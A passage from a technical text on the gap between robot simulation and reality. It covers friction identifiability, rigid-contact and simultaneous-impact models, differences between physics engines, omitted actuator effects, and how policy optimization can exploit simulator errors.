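*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that contact settings fitted in one physics engine can fail in another. Yang and colleagues recorded a robot picking up a sponge and replayed the same commands in simulation. Fitting in MuJoCo gave the sponge a friction coefficient of 1.54. When they transferred the fitted contact settings unchanged to PhysX, the error in the sponge's position rose from 25.5 mm to 524.6 mm because the gripper no longer lifted it. A separate fit in PhysX, with different contact settings for the fingers, gave a coefficient of 1.2, and the simulated robot completed the task. Yang and colleagues do not attribute the failure to friction alone, since PhysX has no exact equivalent of MuJoCo's soft-contact settings.

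They also had trouble with a whiteboard pen, which rolled away in PhysX before the gripper could close on it. To keep it in place, they added rotational damping of 500 per second, enough to stop a freely spinning pen within a few milliseconds. They describe the damping as an adaptation to the engine, not a measurement of rolling friction. The simulated robot then completed the task, but a policy that needed the pen to roll would get the wrong result.

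### Motions that do not reveal a parameter

Some recordings contain too little information to fix a parameter, however accurate the measurements and the model. If a contact sticks while carrying a sideways force F, Coulomb's law requires only that

μ ≥ F/N

If a block stays put on a 10-degree slope, the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.18. It could also be 0.5 or 0.9, because any larger value would keep the block still too.

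The close agreement between the two Cassie fits therefore means little. Cassie's feet did not slip in the recorded landings, so changing the coefficient barely affected the error. Fazeli and colleagues faced the same problem with impacts that stuck. To stop the fitted coefficient from drifting upwards, they capped it at the lowest value for which the model predicted sticking. Such a value is still only a lower bound. If an optimizer later finds a gait that pushes harder sideways, we cannot tell from the data whether the foot will slip.

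Engineers call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value. Yang and colleagues tested this for the mass of a kettle that a robot grasped, lifted, tilted and put back. They varied the simulated mass from 0.4 to 1.6 kg, but the error stayed between 29.2 and 29.4 mm. The robot's arm was following position commands, so it moved the kettle along nearly the same path regardless of its mass. Mass would matter much more if the arm threw the kettle or had weaker motors. A simulator with the wrong mass could therefore match the recording closely but badly mispredict a throw.

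In other cases, no motion of the machine can separate the parameters. Consider a motor that turns a link about a fixed vertical axis. The motor's torque depends on the link only through its moment of inertia about that axis, so torque measurements cannot determine the link's mass. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (Wensing, Niemeyer and Slotine, 2017) shows that, in chains of links, undetectable changes in mass and inertia amount to transfers from one link to the next across a joint. The number of parameters that a data set can identify also depends on the motions in it.

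A full model of a robot arm has many such parameters. Yang and colleagues used 98 numbers to describe the mass, inertia, friction and sensor offsets of each seven-joint arm. They note that joint torques are not enough to determine all of these numbers separately. They arrived at a plausible but not unique set of values by running separate experiments for friction and for motor inertia, penalizing large departures from the original design values, and limiting each link's mass to between 50% and 150% of its design value.

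Friction can have the same redundancy. *Dynamic Model of Planar Sliding* (2018) describes the friction under a sliding object with four numbers, of which only three combinations affect the motion. Two simulators can use different values for all four numbers and still predict the same slide. Wrong values of this kind are harmless as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same. If an engineer moves the link on the vertical axis to a walking robot, the link's mass starts to matter, because the legs have to carry it.

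### Recent engine comparisons

Newer comparisons show that a carefully measured friction coefficient can still produce different motions in different engines. Wang and colleagues tested Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with friction coefficients measured on a slope and all other settings at their defaults. In one test, a metal cube rode on a spinning turntable. The researchers divided each engine's error by the typical deviation of a single real trial from the average, so a score below 1 means the engine was closer to the average than a typical real trial. Isaac Sim scored 0.17, Genesis 0.57 and Newton 20. At another turntable speed the order reversed, and Isaac Sim scored 5.7, Genesis 3.1 and Newton 2.0.

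The names of the materials do not determine the friction coefficient. Wang and colleagues list 0.27 for a wooden cube on a wooden slope and 0.38 for a wooden cube on a wooden turntable, so a handbook value for "wood on wood" could be wrong for at least one of them.

Engines can also differ in how they apply Coulomb's law, which limits friction equally in every direction along the surface, so that the permitted contact forces form a cone. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and simulators, one family of solvers replaces the cone with a pyramid to simplify the calculation, and this biases friction towards the pyramid's corners. If an engine limits friction to μN separately along two perpendicular directions, the combined force along the diagonal can reach 1.41μN. A coefficient of 0.3 then acts like 0.42 for a diagonal push. An optimizer could gain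 grip by turning the robot 45 degrees, without violating conservation of energy.

Differences between engines can decide whether a task succeeds. *GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a new engine, simulated a robot arm that gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it violently. The arm held on in 0 of 90 trials in the standard version of MuJoCo, 60 in Isaac Sim and Genesis, and all 90 in the new engine. The paper treats holding on as the correct result, but the test was done only in simulation, so it doesn't show how often a real gripper would drop the objects.

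Comparisons with exact solutions, like the Kamino tests, cannot show whether a coefficient is realistic either. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) tests solvers on a pushed box with μ = 0.4, a value for ceramic on wood. If μ were 0.2 or 0.6 in both the simulation and the exact solution, a correct solver would match equally well.

For *GPUSimBench* (2026), researchers rolled a ball into an array of cubes, measured the objects' friction and bounce, and compared the cubes' final positions in reality and in simulation. They compared whole distributions, which suits collisions whose outcomes vary from run to run.

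*Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) reports that fitting MuJoCo's contact parameters to a few real trajectories made its predictions much more accurate but did not remove all the error. The paper attributes the remaining error to the form of MuJoCo's contact model, which no choice of parameters can change.

These errors do little harm in some uses of a simulator. Yang and colleagues compared policies' simulated and real task scores for 14 combinations of robot and task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.055 before they fitted the simulator's parameters and 0.044 afterwards, so even the unfitted simulator predicted the scores fairly well. But they had trained the policies on data from real robots, so no optimizer had searched the simulator for behaviour that scored well because a parameter was wrong.

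## Treating bodies as rigid and contact as instantaneous

Robot simulators commonly assume that solid bodies never deform. This assumption affects how they handle every collision and grip, and no choice of friction coefficient can fully correct for it.

### What rigid contact assumes

When real objects collide, the material near the contact compresses slightly and springs back, and vibrations spread through the rest of the body. Aouaj, Padois and Saccon (2020) say in *Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models* that an impact typically lasts 5 to 10 ms for robot arms like theirs.

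Fazeli and colleagues list the assumptions that replace this process in a rigid-contact model:

- The bodies do not deform noticeably. If they are also convex (without dents or hollows), the model needs to consider only one contact point.
- The impact takes no time, so velocities jump from one value to another.
- Positions and angles stay the same during the impact.

Simulators use these assumptions mainly because modeling deformation takes far more computation and requires more material properties. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists this trade-off as one of four main sources of the difference between simulation and reality. *TactileLab* (2026), which simulates touch sensors with a soft rubber surface, also uses rigid bodies for speed, but recommends soft-body simulation where the amount of computation matters less.

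### How restitution and friction select one outcome

To pick one impulse from the permitted part of the energy ellipse, most rigid models use two rules.

The restitution rule sets how strongly the bodies separate. In Newton's version, the contact point leaves the surface at a fixed fraction ε of its arrival speed. In Poisson's version, the impulse while the bodies spring apart is a fraction ε of the impulse while they press together. The friction rule is Coulomb's law applied to impulses.

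Consider again the 1 kg disc that hits the floor at 3 m/s sideways and 2 m/s downwards. If ε is 0.5, the disc must leave at 1 m/s upwards, so the outward impulse is 1 × (2 + 1) = 3 N·s. Friction can then supply up to 3μ along the floor. It takes 1 N·s to stop the rim from sliding, so the impulse along the floor is

P_t = −3μ if μ < 1/3, and P_t = −1 if μ ≥ 1/3

Each pair of values for μ and ε gives exactly one outcome. The impulse never goes beyond −1, because friction in this model stops acting once the sliding stops. The impulse on a real rubber ball can go further, because the ball's surface stretches sideways during the impact and springs back, which can reverse the direction of sliding.

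### Two thousand drops

To compare the six rigid models with real impacts, Fazeli and colleagues had a robot release flat plastic objects between two lubricated vertical sheets of glass, which kept the motion in one plane. A magnetic latch let the robot set the starting position and velocity through the glass. Cameras tracked each object 250 times a second. To get accurate velocities, the researchers fitted parabolas to the object's free flight before and after impact.

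They recorded 2,000 drops and kept the 1,718 that passed a series of tests for tracking errors. One test checked that the object's energy stayed constant in free flight and fell during contact. The models' predictions also satisfy the energy limit, but they often disagreed with the recordings.

For each model, the researchers fitted one friction coefficient and one restitution coefficient to random sets of 120 drops. They counted how often each model was the most and the least accurate of the six. Finally, they calculated for how many drops each model could reproduce the measured impulse with some choice of the two coefficients.

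| Model | Fitted friction | Fitted restitution | Most accurate (% of drops) | Least accurate (% of drops) | Within reach (% of drops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drumwright–Shell | 0.081 | 0.516 | 4 | 11 | 35.5 |
| Anitescu–Potra, Poisson | 0.101 | 0.526 | 7 | 6 | 35.7 |
| Anitescu–Potra, Newton | 0.084 | 0.547 | 25 | 0 | 45.8 |
| Mirtich | 0.062 | 0.558 | 17 | 43 | 41.3 |
| Wang–Mason | 0.120 | 0.537 | 16 | 10 | 45.5 |
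| Whittaker | 0.111 | 0.484 | 31 | 30 | 45.6 |

For more than half of the drops, no setting of a given model could reproduce the measured impulse (last column). This is a more serious problem than the mismatch with the slope test's friction of 0.3.

Some of these drops involved the reversed sliding that all six models rule out. In others the contact point was directly below the object's centre of mass. The range of impulses a model can predict is then so narrow that a small measurement error is enough to put the measured impulse outside it. The low percentages therefore somewhat overstate the models' faults, since a near miss counts the same as a large one.

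The errors also varied with the type of impact, and were largest when the contact point had almost no sideways momentum or when that momentum changed direction. A search that rewards clean landings without sliding would therefore favour the kind of impact these models predict worst.

### The best that any rigid model could do

A better rigid model might account for more of the drops, so Fazeli and colleagues also calculated a limit on the accuracy of all such models. For each drop, they considered every impulse that the energy and contact conditions allow and chose the one that best explained the measured outcome. They call the result the ideal rigid-body bound. It can't be used for prediction because it requires the measured outcome, but no model that assumes rigid bodies and a single contact point can be more accurate.

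Even this bound left some error. The measurements give three changes in velocity (sideways, vertical and spin), but an impulse at a point has only two components. A force at a point cannot twist a body about that point, so in the model the object's angular momentum about the contact point stays constant. If the measured velocities break this condition, no impulse fits them exactly. A real contact covers a small patch, and forces across that patch can twist the object.

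Measurement errors could produce the same mismatch, and the drop data alone cannot separate the two causes. A companion paper by Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models*, helps to separate them by training statistical models on the same impacts. Models that could predict only an impulse at a point did better than the six standard models, but at best approached the bound. Models that could also predict a twist did significantly better than the bound after about 300 training examples. Random measurement noise cannot be learned, so at least part of the remaining error probably comes from the assumption of a single contact point.

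### Impacts at two points

Rigid models become less reliable when a body strikes at two points at nearly the same time. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) gives the example of a phone that lands squarely on two corners. Suppose the phone is 7 cm wide and 15 cm tall, weighs 0.2 kg, and falls 20 cm onto its short edge. Suppose also that it does not bounce and that the floor is rough enough to stop the corners slipping.

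If a simulator resolves both impacts together, the phone stops and stays upright. If the left corner lands very slightly before the right, the phone starts to turn about the left corner. The impulse at that corner cannot change the angular momentum about it, so the phone turns at 7.6 radians per second. The right corner then strikes, and the phone pivots about it at 5.6 radians per second with 0.028 J of kinetic energy. Tipping over takes 0.015 J, so the phone falls to the right. If the right corner lands first, the phone falls to the left. All three outcomes satisfy the conservation laws and the contact conditions.

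Halm and Posa's main walking example is a machine with two straight legs hinged at the hip. The trailing foot is already on the ground when the leading foot lands, so the impact involves two contacts without requiring both feet to land together. When the legs are 156 degrees apart, a widely used rigid model has three valid solutions. The leading foot sticks in all three, but the trailing foot can lift off, slide or stay where it is.

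In Halm and Posa's model, the impulses at the two feet can grow in any order and at any relative rate. The model reproduces all three outcomes and a range of motions between them. If the impulses alternate between the feet, the leading foot can lift off while the trailing foot stays down. An ordinary simulator has to return one outcome, and its solver may consistently produce the same one. A step of 156 degrees is far wider than a normal stride, but Halm and Posa also found several outcomes for a box that slides into a wall and for a disk that falls onto two others. For the disks, the standard model predicts only that the stack stays standing, while their model predicts that it can also fall apart.

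They warn that a method that plans motions in a simulator may rely on one of these ambiguous impacts without detecting the ambiguity. Baranyai and Várkonyi (2017), in *Zeno chattering of rigid bodies with multiple point contacts*, found the same ambiguity when they studied flat-bottomed objects rattling to rest. For some simultaneous impacts, one common model predicted that the object would stop and another that it would topple, so they classified the outcome as undecidable.

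A designer can sometimes avoid the problem. Seghete and Murphey looked for conditions that give a simultaneous impact only one solution, and asked whether a robot could control its posture at impact to keep the outcome predictable. In the phone calculation, for example, a uniform block at least 1.41 times as wide as it is tall comes to rest whichever corner lands first, provided its corners do not slip or bounce.

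### Approximations in common engines

Most engines add further approximations to the rigid-body assumption. Le Lidec and colleagues compared them against three contact laws. The Signorini condition requires that bodies don't overlap, that contact forces don't pull, and that these forces vanish when the bodies separate. Coulomb's law limits friction. The maximum dissipation principle requires sliding friction to remove energy as fast as Coulomb's law permits, so the friction force points directly against the sliding.

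The study used its own versions of the main solvers, built on a common software base, so its results describe the contact models and not necessarily the latest release of each engine. In one test, a cube slid across a flat floor.

| Contact model | Example engines | Laws it keeps | Error in the sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | ODE, Bullet, PhysX | Signorini | Drifts sideways |
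| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, Drake | Coulomb, maximum dissipation | Bounces above the floor |
| RaiSim's own model | RaiSim | Signorini, Coulomb | Loses too little energy |
| Nonlinear complementarity | Some research simulators | All three | Closely matches the exact energy loss |

The first three models break at least one contact law, so a suitable check can find the error without any measurements. The check has to test the right law, however. In the cone model, a sliding body can feel the floor across a gap of up to

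gap = Δt × μ × sliding speed

With a time step of 4 ms, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 2 m/s, the gap between the body and the floor is 4 mm. Shorter time steps make it smaller. A check that the body does not overlap the floor and that the floor does not pull on it would pass, but a check that the floor exerts no force across a gap would fail.

MuJoCo bases the softness of a contact on the inertia at that point rather than on the material, and Le Lidec and colleagues found no physical justification for this. In their tests, softening friction this way made a standing robot's feet oscillate sideways when they should have stayed still.

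The nonlinear model satisfies all three laws but can still give misleading forces. When a cube rests on four corners, many combinations of friction forces produce the same motion. Some solvers return a combination that stretches the cube, with the forces at opposite corners cancelling out. The motion is correct, but a real force sensor might not measure those forces. A policy that uses simulated force readings could therefore learn to respond to forces that do not exist on the real machine.

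The choice of contact model matters more when contacts slide more. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a walking controller for Solo-12, a four-legged robot. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot's speed was nearly the same with every contact model. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, its speed with the cone model and with RaiSim's model clearly differed from its speed with the nonlinear model.

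### How an optimizer can use rigidity

A simulator that obeys all three contact laws would still treat a cardboard box as perfectly rigid. An optimizer could exploit this rigidity in several ways to get a higher score.

One exploit relies on a perfectly sharp edge. Suppose the goal is to tip a box over with as little work as possible. In simulation, the optimized robot slowly tilts the box until its centre of mass is 5 mm past the bottom edge, then lets go. The box falls over because its rigid edge is a line. If the real edge has crushed into a strip 2 cm wide, the box stays balanced until its centre of mass is 1 cm past the middle of the strip, so a robot that lets go at 5 mm lets go too early.

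Another exploit depends on two impacts happening at exactly the same time. If the task is to stand a phone on end quickly, a simulator that always resolves the impacts of the two bottom corners together lets the robot drop the phone from any height and have it land upright. The optimizer would choose a high drop to save time, but the real phone would fall over.

A third is to assume that a grip takes hold at once. Suppose a robot needs to squeeze a box with 20 N and the cardboard gives 1 mm for every 4 N. The robot's palm has to move 5 mm after first touching the box, which takes 50 ms at 10 cm/s. A policy trained on a rigid box could start to lift before the grip is firm enough.

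Experiments with real cardboard show failures of this general kind. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents PGDG, a method for training two-armed robots. It starts from one human demonstration, tries many variations in simulation, and trains a neural network to imitate those that succeed. Three of the four test tasks involved turning a 24-by-18-by-12-inch cardboard box, and the fourth involved passing a bar from one arm to the other.

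Dai and colleagues ran 40 real trials of each task, and the main cause of failure was unexpected slipping. The simulator treated the box as rigid, but the real cardboard compressed under the robot's hands and its edges became rounded. The researchers think this lowered the effective friction and changed the direction in which the surfaces pushed on each other.

A small tilt in the surface can make a contact slip much more easily. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a contact holds as long as the force on it is within 38.7 degrees of the perpendicular to the surface. If the surface tilts by 10 degrees, the limit on one side falls to 28.7 degrees, and the contact slips as if the coefficient were 0.55. The simulated training runs for the box tasks used coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2, so they would not have covered this case.

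In the fastest task, the robot flips the box in less than half a second. The policy succeeded in 93% of simulated trials and 82% of real ones. Each setting had 40 trials, so the difference is about four trials and could be due to chance. A simpler method that only adjusted the demonstration for the box's starting position succeeded in 38% of simulated trials and 35% of real ones, so PGDG was much better on the real robot despite the slipping.

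These results show that a rigid simulation leaves out a real cause of failure, but not that the search chose motions because the simulated box was rigid. Slipping was also the main failure in the task with the bar, so an ordinary error in the friction coefficient may explain some of it.

### Where rigid models work well

Rigid models predict many motions accurately. Aouaj and colleagues recorded 18 impacts in which a robot arm struck a hard wooden table with a round metal tip at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s. They predicted the arm's velocity after each impact using a rigid-body model of the arm, assuming only that the tip stops moving into the table, with no friction or bounce.

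The real joints vibrated for about 100 ms after an impact, probably because the gears flex, whereas a rigid model predicts no vibration. When the researchers separated out the vibration, the rigid model predicted the underlying motion well. They note that similar models have worked for planning walking motions, hitting flying objects and estimating how likely a dropped object is to land in each position. The arm's impacts were slow and involved one hard contact, so they avoided most of the difficulties described above. A policy that reacts to joint speeds during the first 100 ms would still encounter vibrations that were missing from its training.

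The Cassie landings and the walking tests on flat ground suggest that low-speed contact without slipping is another favourable case. The *TactileLab* simulation also assumes no slipping between the sensor's rubber surface and the object. This generally holds once a policy has learned a stable grip, but a knock can make the object slip and leave the robot unable to recover.

Flexibility in the real robot can also make up for its absence in the simulator. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports on policies trained in a rigid-body simulator and used without further training on a real flexible arm, which bends when motors pull on its tendons. In both tasks the real success rate was slightly higher than the simulated one, although 20 real trials are too few to draw much from the difference. The paper suggests that the arm's bending absorbs small movement errors that a stiff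 arm would pass on to the object.

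## Physical effects missing from the model

Some errors occur because the model has no term for a physical process. An engineer can't correct them by entering a better number, as they could with a wrong friction coefficient.

If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the real machine's behavior across all the conditions that matter, the error was in a parameter. The sliding puck is an example, since a friction coefficient of 0.2 gives the right stopping distance at every launch speed. If no setting works, the equations have the wrong form, because they either simplify a process, as rigid-contact models do, or omit it.

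### A brake with a delay

Suppose a motor brakes a cart with a force proportional to the cart's measured speed. If v is the speed, v′ its rate of change and K the gain (how hard the motor brakes for a given speed), the model is

v′ = −Kv

The speed decays exponentially, and the cart loses 99% of it in 4.6/K seconds. In this model a larger K always stops the cart sooner, so an optimizer that minimizes stopping time will keep raising K.

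On the real cart, the sensor, computer and motor take a time τ to respond. The force therefore depends on the speed a moment earlier:

v′(t) = −K v(t − τ)

To find where the motion becomes unstable, try a steady oscillation, v = cos(ωt), which neither grows nor dies away. It satisfies the equation only if

cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = K sin(ωτ)

The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = K, so oscillations die away when Kτ is below π/2 and grow when it is above. A delay of 20 ms therefore limits K to about 78 per second.

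| Gain K (per second) | Time to lose 99% of speed in the model (s) | Real cart with a 20 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | Slows smoothly, at a rate of 13 per second instead of 10 |
| 50 | 0.092 | Rocks back and forth, with each cycle 22% the size of the last |
| 78.5 | 0.059 | Rocks back and forth indefinitely |
| 100 | 0.046 | Rocks 13 times a second, with each cycle 1.9 times the size of the last |

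If an optimizer picks K = 100, energy balances exactly in the simulation, but the real cart is unstable. The simulated brake, like any damping force, removes exactly the cart's kinetic energy, whatever the value of K. On the real cart, the force is delayed, and sometimes the cart has already reversed by the time it arrives, so the motor speeds the cart up instead of slowing it down. Energy still balances, because the extra energy comes from the power supply.

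The delay counts as an omitted effect because the model's solution is a decaying exponential, which never changes sign. No value of K can make the modeled cart roll backwards, so a single recorded overshoot shows that the model is missing something.

### When a fitted parameter absorbs a missing effect

At low gain, the delay is easy to mistake for a wrong parameter. Suppose the model includes an adjustable brake strength b, so that v′ = −bKv, and an engineer fits b to a recording made at K = 10. The real speed decays at a rate of about 13 per second, so the fit gives b = 1.3 and matches the recording closely. But the refitted model predicts that a gain of 100 will stop the cart even sooner than the original model predicted. The fit therefore improves the prediction at low gain but makes it worse at the gain the optimizer will choose.

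Something similar can happen with measurements of real motors. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, modelled a robot motor with a 210:1 gearbox. They trained a neural network on torques measured on a test stand, mostly at steady speed. On a separate recording of the joint in motion, the network's position error averaged 14.2 milliradians (0.8 degrees). The error was 8.7 milliradians for a much simpler model fitted to recorded motion, with three adjustable numbers (two controller gains and the rotor's inertia), and 7.5 for a neural network fitted to the same kind of recording. Inertia has no effect at constant speed, so steady measurements cannot show how a motor behaves when it accelerates.

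Kovalev and colleagues also came close to testing directly for an omitted effect. They dropped the three-parameter motor model and let the computer choose a separate torque for every time step, which cut the error from 8.7 to 2.9 milliradians. Fitting the three-parameter model from 25 random starts had produced nearly the same values each time, so much better values probably do not exist. The drop in error therefore suggests that the motor does things the three parameters cannot represent. Those effects probably account for only part of the drop, because freely chosen torques can also fit sensor noise.

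For their walking experiment, Kovalev and colleagues trained two policies for a small robot called miniPi, one with the simulator's default joint settings and one with fitted values for rotor inertia, friction and damping. Over ten runs of seven seconds each, the first policy walked 1.12 m on average and veered by 109 degrees, while the second walked 1.64 m and veered by 27 degrees. Changing three existing numbers brought most of the improvement, so the problem was largely parameter error rather than missing physics. But they describe the fitted values as effective parameters, not estimates of hardware properties, so like fitted friction coefficients, the values may not suit other motions.

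### The main omissions in robot simulators

Aljalbout and colleagues match most sources of the reality gap to a symptom on the real robot. Most of the entries below come from their catalogue.

| Omitted effect | What the real machine does | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Motor lag and command delay | Torque arrives late, and rapid commands come out weaker | Jerky or unstable motion, especially at speed |
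| Torque limits | Available torque levels off at high current and falls at high speed | Legs sink under load or fail to lift |
| Backlash | Gears have play, so a joint can move slightly without the motor | Jitter and poor fine positioning |
| Flexible joints and links | Parts bend under load and spring back | Vibration, and feet or hands that miss their targets |
| Battery voltage drop | Voltage falls under load and varies with temperature and age | Too little torque for fast accelerations |
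| Heating | Motors and sensors change as they warm up | Performance drops, or the robot shuts down to protect itself |
| Wear | Play, stiffness and friction change with use | A policy that once worked drifts or starts to vibrate |
| Air drag | The air resists motion, roughly with the square of speed | Top speed is too low, or a fast drone leaves its path |
| Drive electronics | Circuits round off small commands and cap current and voltage | Dead spots near zero speed |

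Simulators commonly treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, set out what this leaves out. If V is the voltage, i the current and ω the motor's speed, then

L di/dt = V − Ri − k_e ω

torque = k_t i

R is the electrical resistance, L is the inductance (which resists changes in current), and k_e and k_t are motor constants. The current cannot change instantly. If L/R is 1 ms, the current takes about 3 ms to complete 95% of a change. The motor therefore smooths and delays rapid commands. Bao and colleagues warn that policies trained without this effect tend to be too aggressive or badly timed.

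The same equations show why battery voltage matters most at high speed. Once the current is steady, the torque is k_t(V − k_e ω)/R, which falls linearly as the motor turns faster. Tan and colleagues allowed for a battery voltage between 14.0 and 16.8 V on their four-legged robot, Minitaur. A drop from 16.8 to 14.0 V reduces a motor's maximum torque by 17% at a standstill, and by 42% when the motor is already turning at 60% of its top speed.

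Backlash and flexibility matter more when the task requires precision. *Closing the Reality Gap* represents backlash in a robot hand by setting the torque to zero whenever the joint is within a small angle of its target. With one degree of play, the tip of an 8 cm finger can move 1.4 mm without resistance, which could spoil a delicate grip but would hardly affect a waving motion. A flexible joint with a stiffness of 2,000 N·m per radian twists by 0.02 radians under a torque of 40 N·m, which moves the end of a half-metre leg by a centimetre.

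Drag is negligible for most walking robots. At 3 m/s, a humanoid with a frontal area of 0.5 m² and a drag coefficient of 1 meets about 2.7 N of air resistance, less than 1% of the weight of a 35 kg machine. A 1 kg drone with an area of 0.02 m² at 20 m/s meets 4.8 N, about half its weight. A simulator without drag may therefore be adequate until it is used to optimize flight speed.

Several of these effects depend on what the machine did earlier. A delayed motor responds to old commands, and a motor's temperature depends on the work it has already done. The state in an ordinary rigid-body simulator contains only present positions and velocities, so it cannot store this history. An engineer could lower the simulated torque limit to imitate a weak battery, but a fixed limit cannot imitate a battery whose voltage dips during a jump and recovers afterwards.

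An energy check does not detect the omission either. The simulator does not model a battery or motor windings, so the check has no electrical energy or winding heat to account for. It counts torque times joint speed as the motor's work, and the energy balances even if no real motor could deliver that torque.

Some effects are also hard to add to the model. The software inside a motor unit may filter commands or limit how fast they change, and manufacturers often restrict access to it. An engineer can then see the commands sent to the unit and how the joint moves, but not how the software changes those commands.

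### Transfer failures caused by actuators

The best-documented failures from omitted effects involve actuators, meaning motors together with their gears, electronics and low-level controllers. This is partly because researchers can replace the actuator model, retrain the policy and compare the results on the same robot.

Tan and colleagues first trained Minitaur with the Bullet engine's standard motor control and no delay. The search produced a slow walk in simulation, and the real robot fell over immediately. Part of the trouble was that Bullet computed each motor's response from the position and speed the joint would have at the end of the time step. A real controller has only its latest measurement. For the braked cart, the two rules are

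Bullet's rule: v_new = v/(1 + KΔt)

Real controller: v_new = v(1 − KΔt)

The first is stable for every positive K, while the second becomes unstable once KΔt exceeds 2. High gains that worked in simulation could therefore make the real motors oscillate.

Replacing this with the equations of an ideal motor exposed another omission. The simulated robot could lift its feet, but the real one often couldn't, or sank to the ground. In a real motor, torque stops rising in proportion to current once the current is high enough. Tan and colleagues added a measured curve of torque against current. They also measured the delay by sending a motor a brief pulse and timing how long the sensor took to report the movement. The delay was 3 ms for the robot's microcontroller and typically 15 to 19 ms for the computer that ran the policy. With both changes, the search found a gallop that reached 1.34 m/s in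 simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot.

To measure the effect of the simulator, Tan and colleagues trained three groups of 100 trotting controllers. The first group used the original simulator, the second used the same simulator with random pushes during training, and the third used the improved simulator with pushes. They ran the three controllers with the best simulated scores from each group on the robot, three times each. All nine did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did comparably well on the robot. They report that controllers also failed if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the delay.

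Choosing the best three of 100 controllers by simulated score favours those that benefit from simulator errors, but all three groups went through the same selection, so the comparison is good evidence that the omissions caused the failures. It is weaker evidence that the search exploited them, since a policy can fail on a real robot even if the error gave it no advantage in simulation. In fact, the original motor model seems to have damped the motion too strongly, which would explain the slow walk.

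Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, ran a similar comparison on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Each of its twelve joints has a spring between the motor and the leg, which protects the gears but makes the response harder to predict. They trained policies in the same way with three actuator models:

- The ideal model delivered any commanded torque instantly.
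- The analytical model combined the actuator's own control software with measured physical properties and several adjustable delays.
- The learned model was a small neural network trained on less than four minutes of measurements from the robot.

With the ideal and analytical models, the real robot's legs shook violently and it could not take a single step without falling. Hwangbo and colleagues think the cause was probably delay, as in the cart example. With the learned model, the robot walked. A policy trained for speed used the motors' full 40 N·m of torque and reached 1.5 m/s, close to the 1.58 m/s it reached in simulation. On recordings of trained policies walking, the learned model's torque error was 0.97 N·m, compared with 5.74 N·m for the ideal model.

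The analytical model is harder to classify. Hwangbo and colleagues tuned it for more than a week without much success, partly because the springs make the response time depend on the size of the movement, so a fixed delay that suits small movements is wrong for large ones. But the published model it resembles has nearly a hundred parameters, and a week of tuning by hand cannot rule out that some setting would have worked.

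The same study gives some evidence that policies can tolerate wear. Its policies kept working through more than three months of heavy use, despite changes to the robot's load and a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff.

Better simulators have not removed the problem. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They used a simulator with common settings for this robot and a second version with a learned actuator correction based on 6.5 minutes of recorded walking.

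For jumping, Fey and colleagues first trained policies to copy a reference motion. These worked on the real robot whether or not the simulator had been corrected. They then trained the policies further to jump as high as possible. On the robot, the policy from the uncorrected simulator failed on landing, while the one from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed stably. They call this consistent with a policy exploiting errors in the actuator model. The two stages support that reading, because the uncorrected simulator was good enough until the policies were trained to maximize height. Demonstrating the exploit directly would require identifying the simulated torques that made the extra height or the landing possible and showing that the real motors could not produce them.

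The running tests revealed a less visible failure. At commanded speeds of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 m/s, both policies ran at similar speeds, which hid the fact that the one from the corrected simulator used 20% less torque. At 3.0 m/s it kept running, while the other overheated the motors within a few seconds and triggered the robot's protection system.

The torque saving may not come entirely from the better actuator model. Fey and colleagues trained only the uncorrected policies with extra random variation in the robot's properties, which can make a policy cautious and inefficient. Their correction also does not model motor temperature. The corrected policy stayed cool enough because it used less torque, but nothing in its simulator would stop a later search from finding a faster run that overheats the motors.

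Engineers usually change the simulator to match the machine, as *Closing the Reality Gap* does by adding backlash and torque limits. They can also change the machine to match the simulator. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a controller on each joint makes the real motor follow the simple response that the simulator uses. This can hide lag and friction from the policy, but only while the commands stay within the motor's speed and torque limits.

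## How optimization seeks out model error

A policy can fail on the real machine without having exploited an error in the simulator. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues give a common example in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. Simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy may send motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving. If stronger commands would have scored just as well in simulation, the policy gained nothing from the error.

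### Telling an exploit from a plain failure

To separate the two cases, compare the policy π with a reference policy π₀ that already works on the real machine. If J is the score, the advantage of π is

A_sim = J_sim(π) − J_sim(π₀) in simulation

A_real = J_real(π) − J_real(π₀) in reality

The policy is an exploit if A_sim is positive, correcting the simulator's error removes that advantage, and A_real is zero or negative. To check the effect of the correction, an engineer reruns both policies in the corrected simulator without training them further.

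The sliding puck meets all three conditions. In simulation, the optimizer's launch beats the fastest launch that works on the real floor. When simulated with the correct friction coefficient, the same launch overshoots the limit, as it does in reality.

If the reference is a robot that stands still, almost any walking policy has an advantage in simulation, so every fall on the real robot would look like an exploit.

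Suppose the reference policy walks at 1.0 m/s in the original simulator, in the corrected simulator and on the real robot. Four other policies might compare with it as follows:

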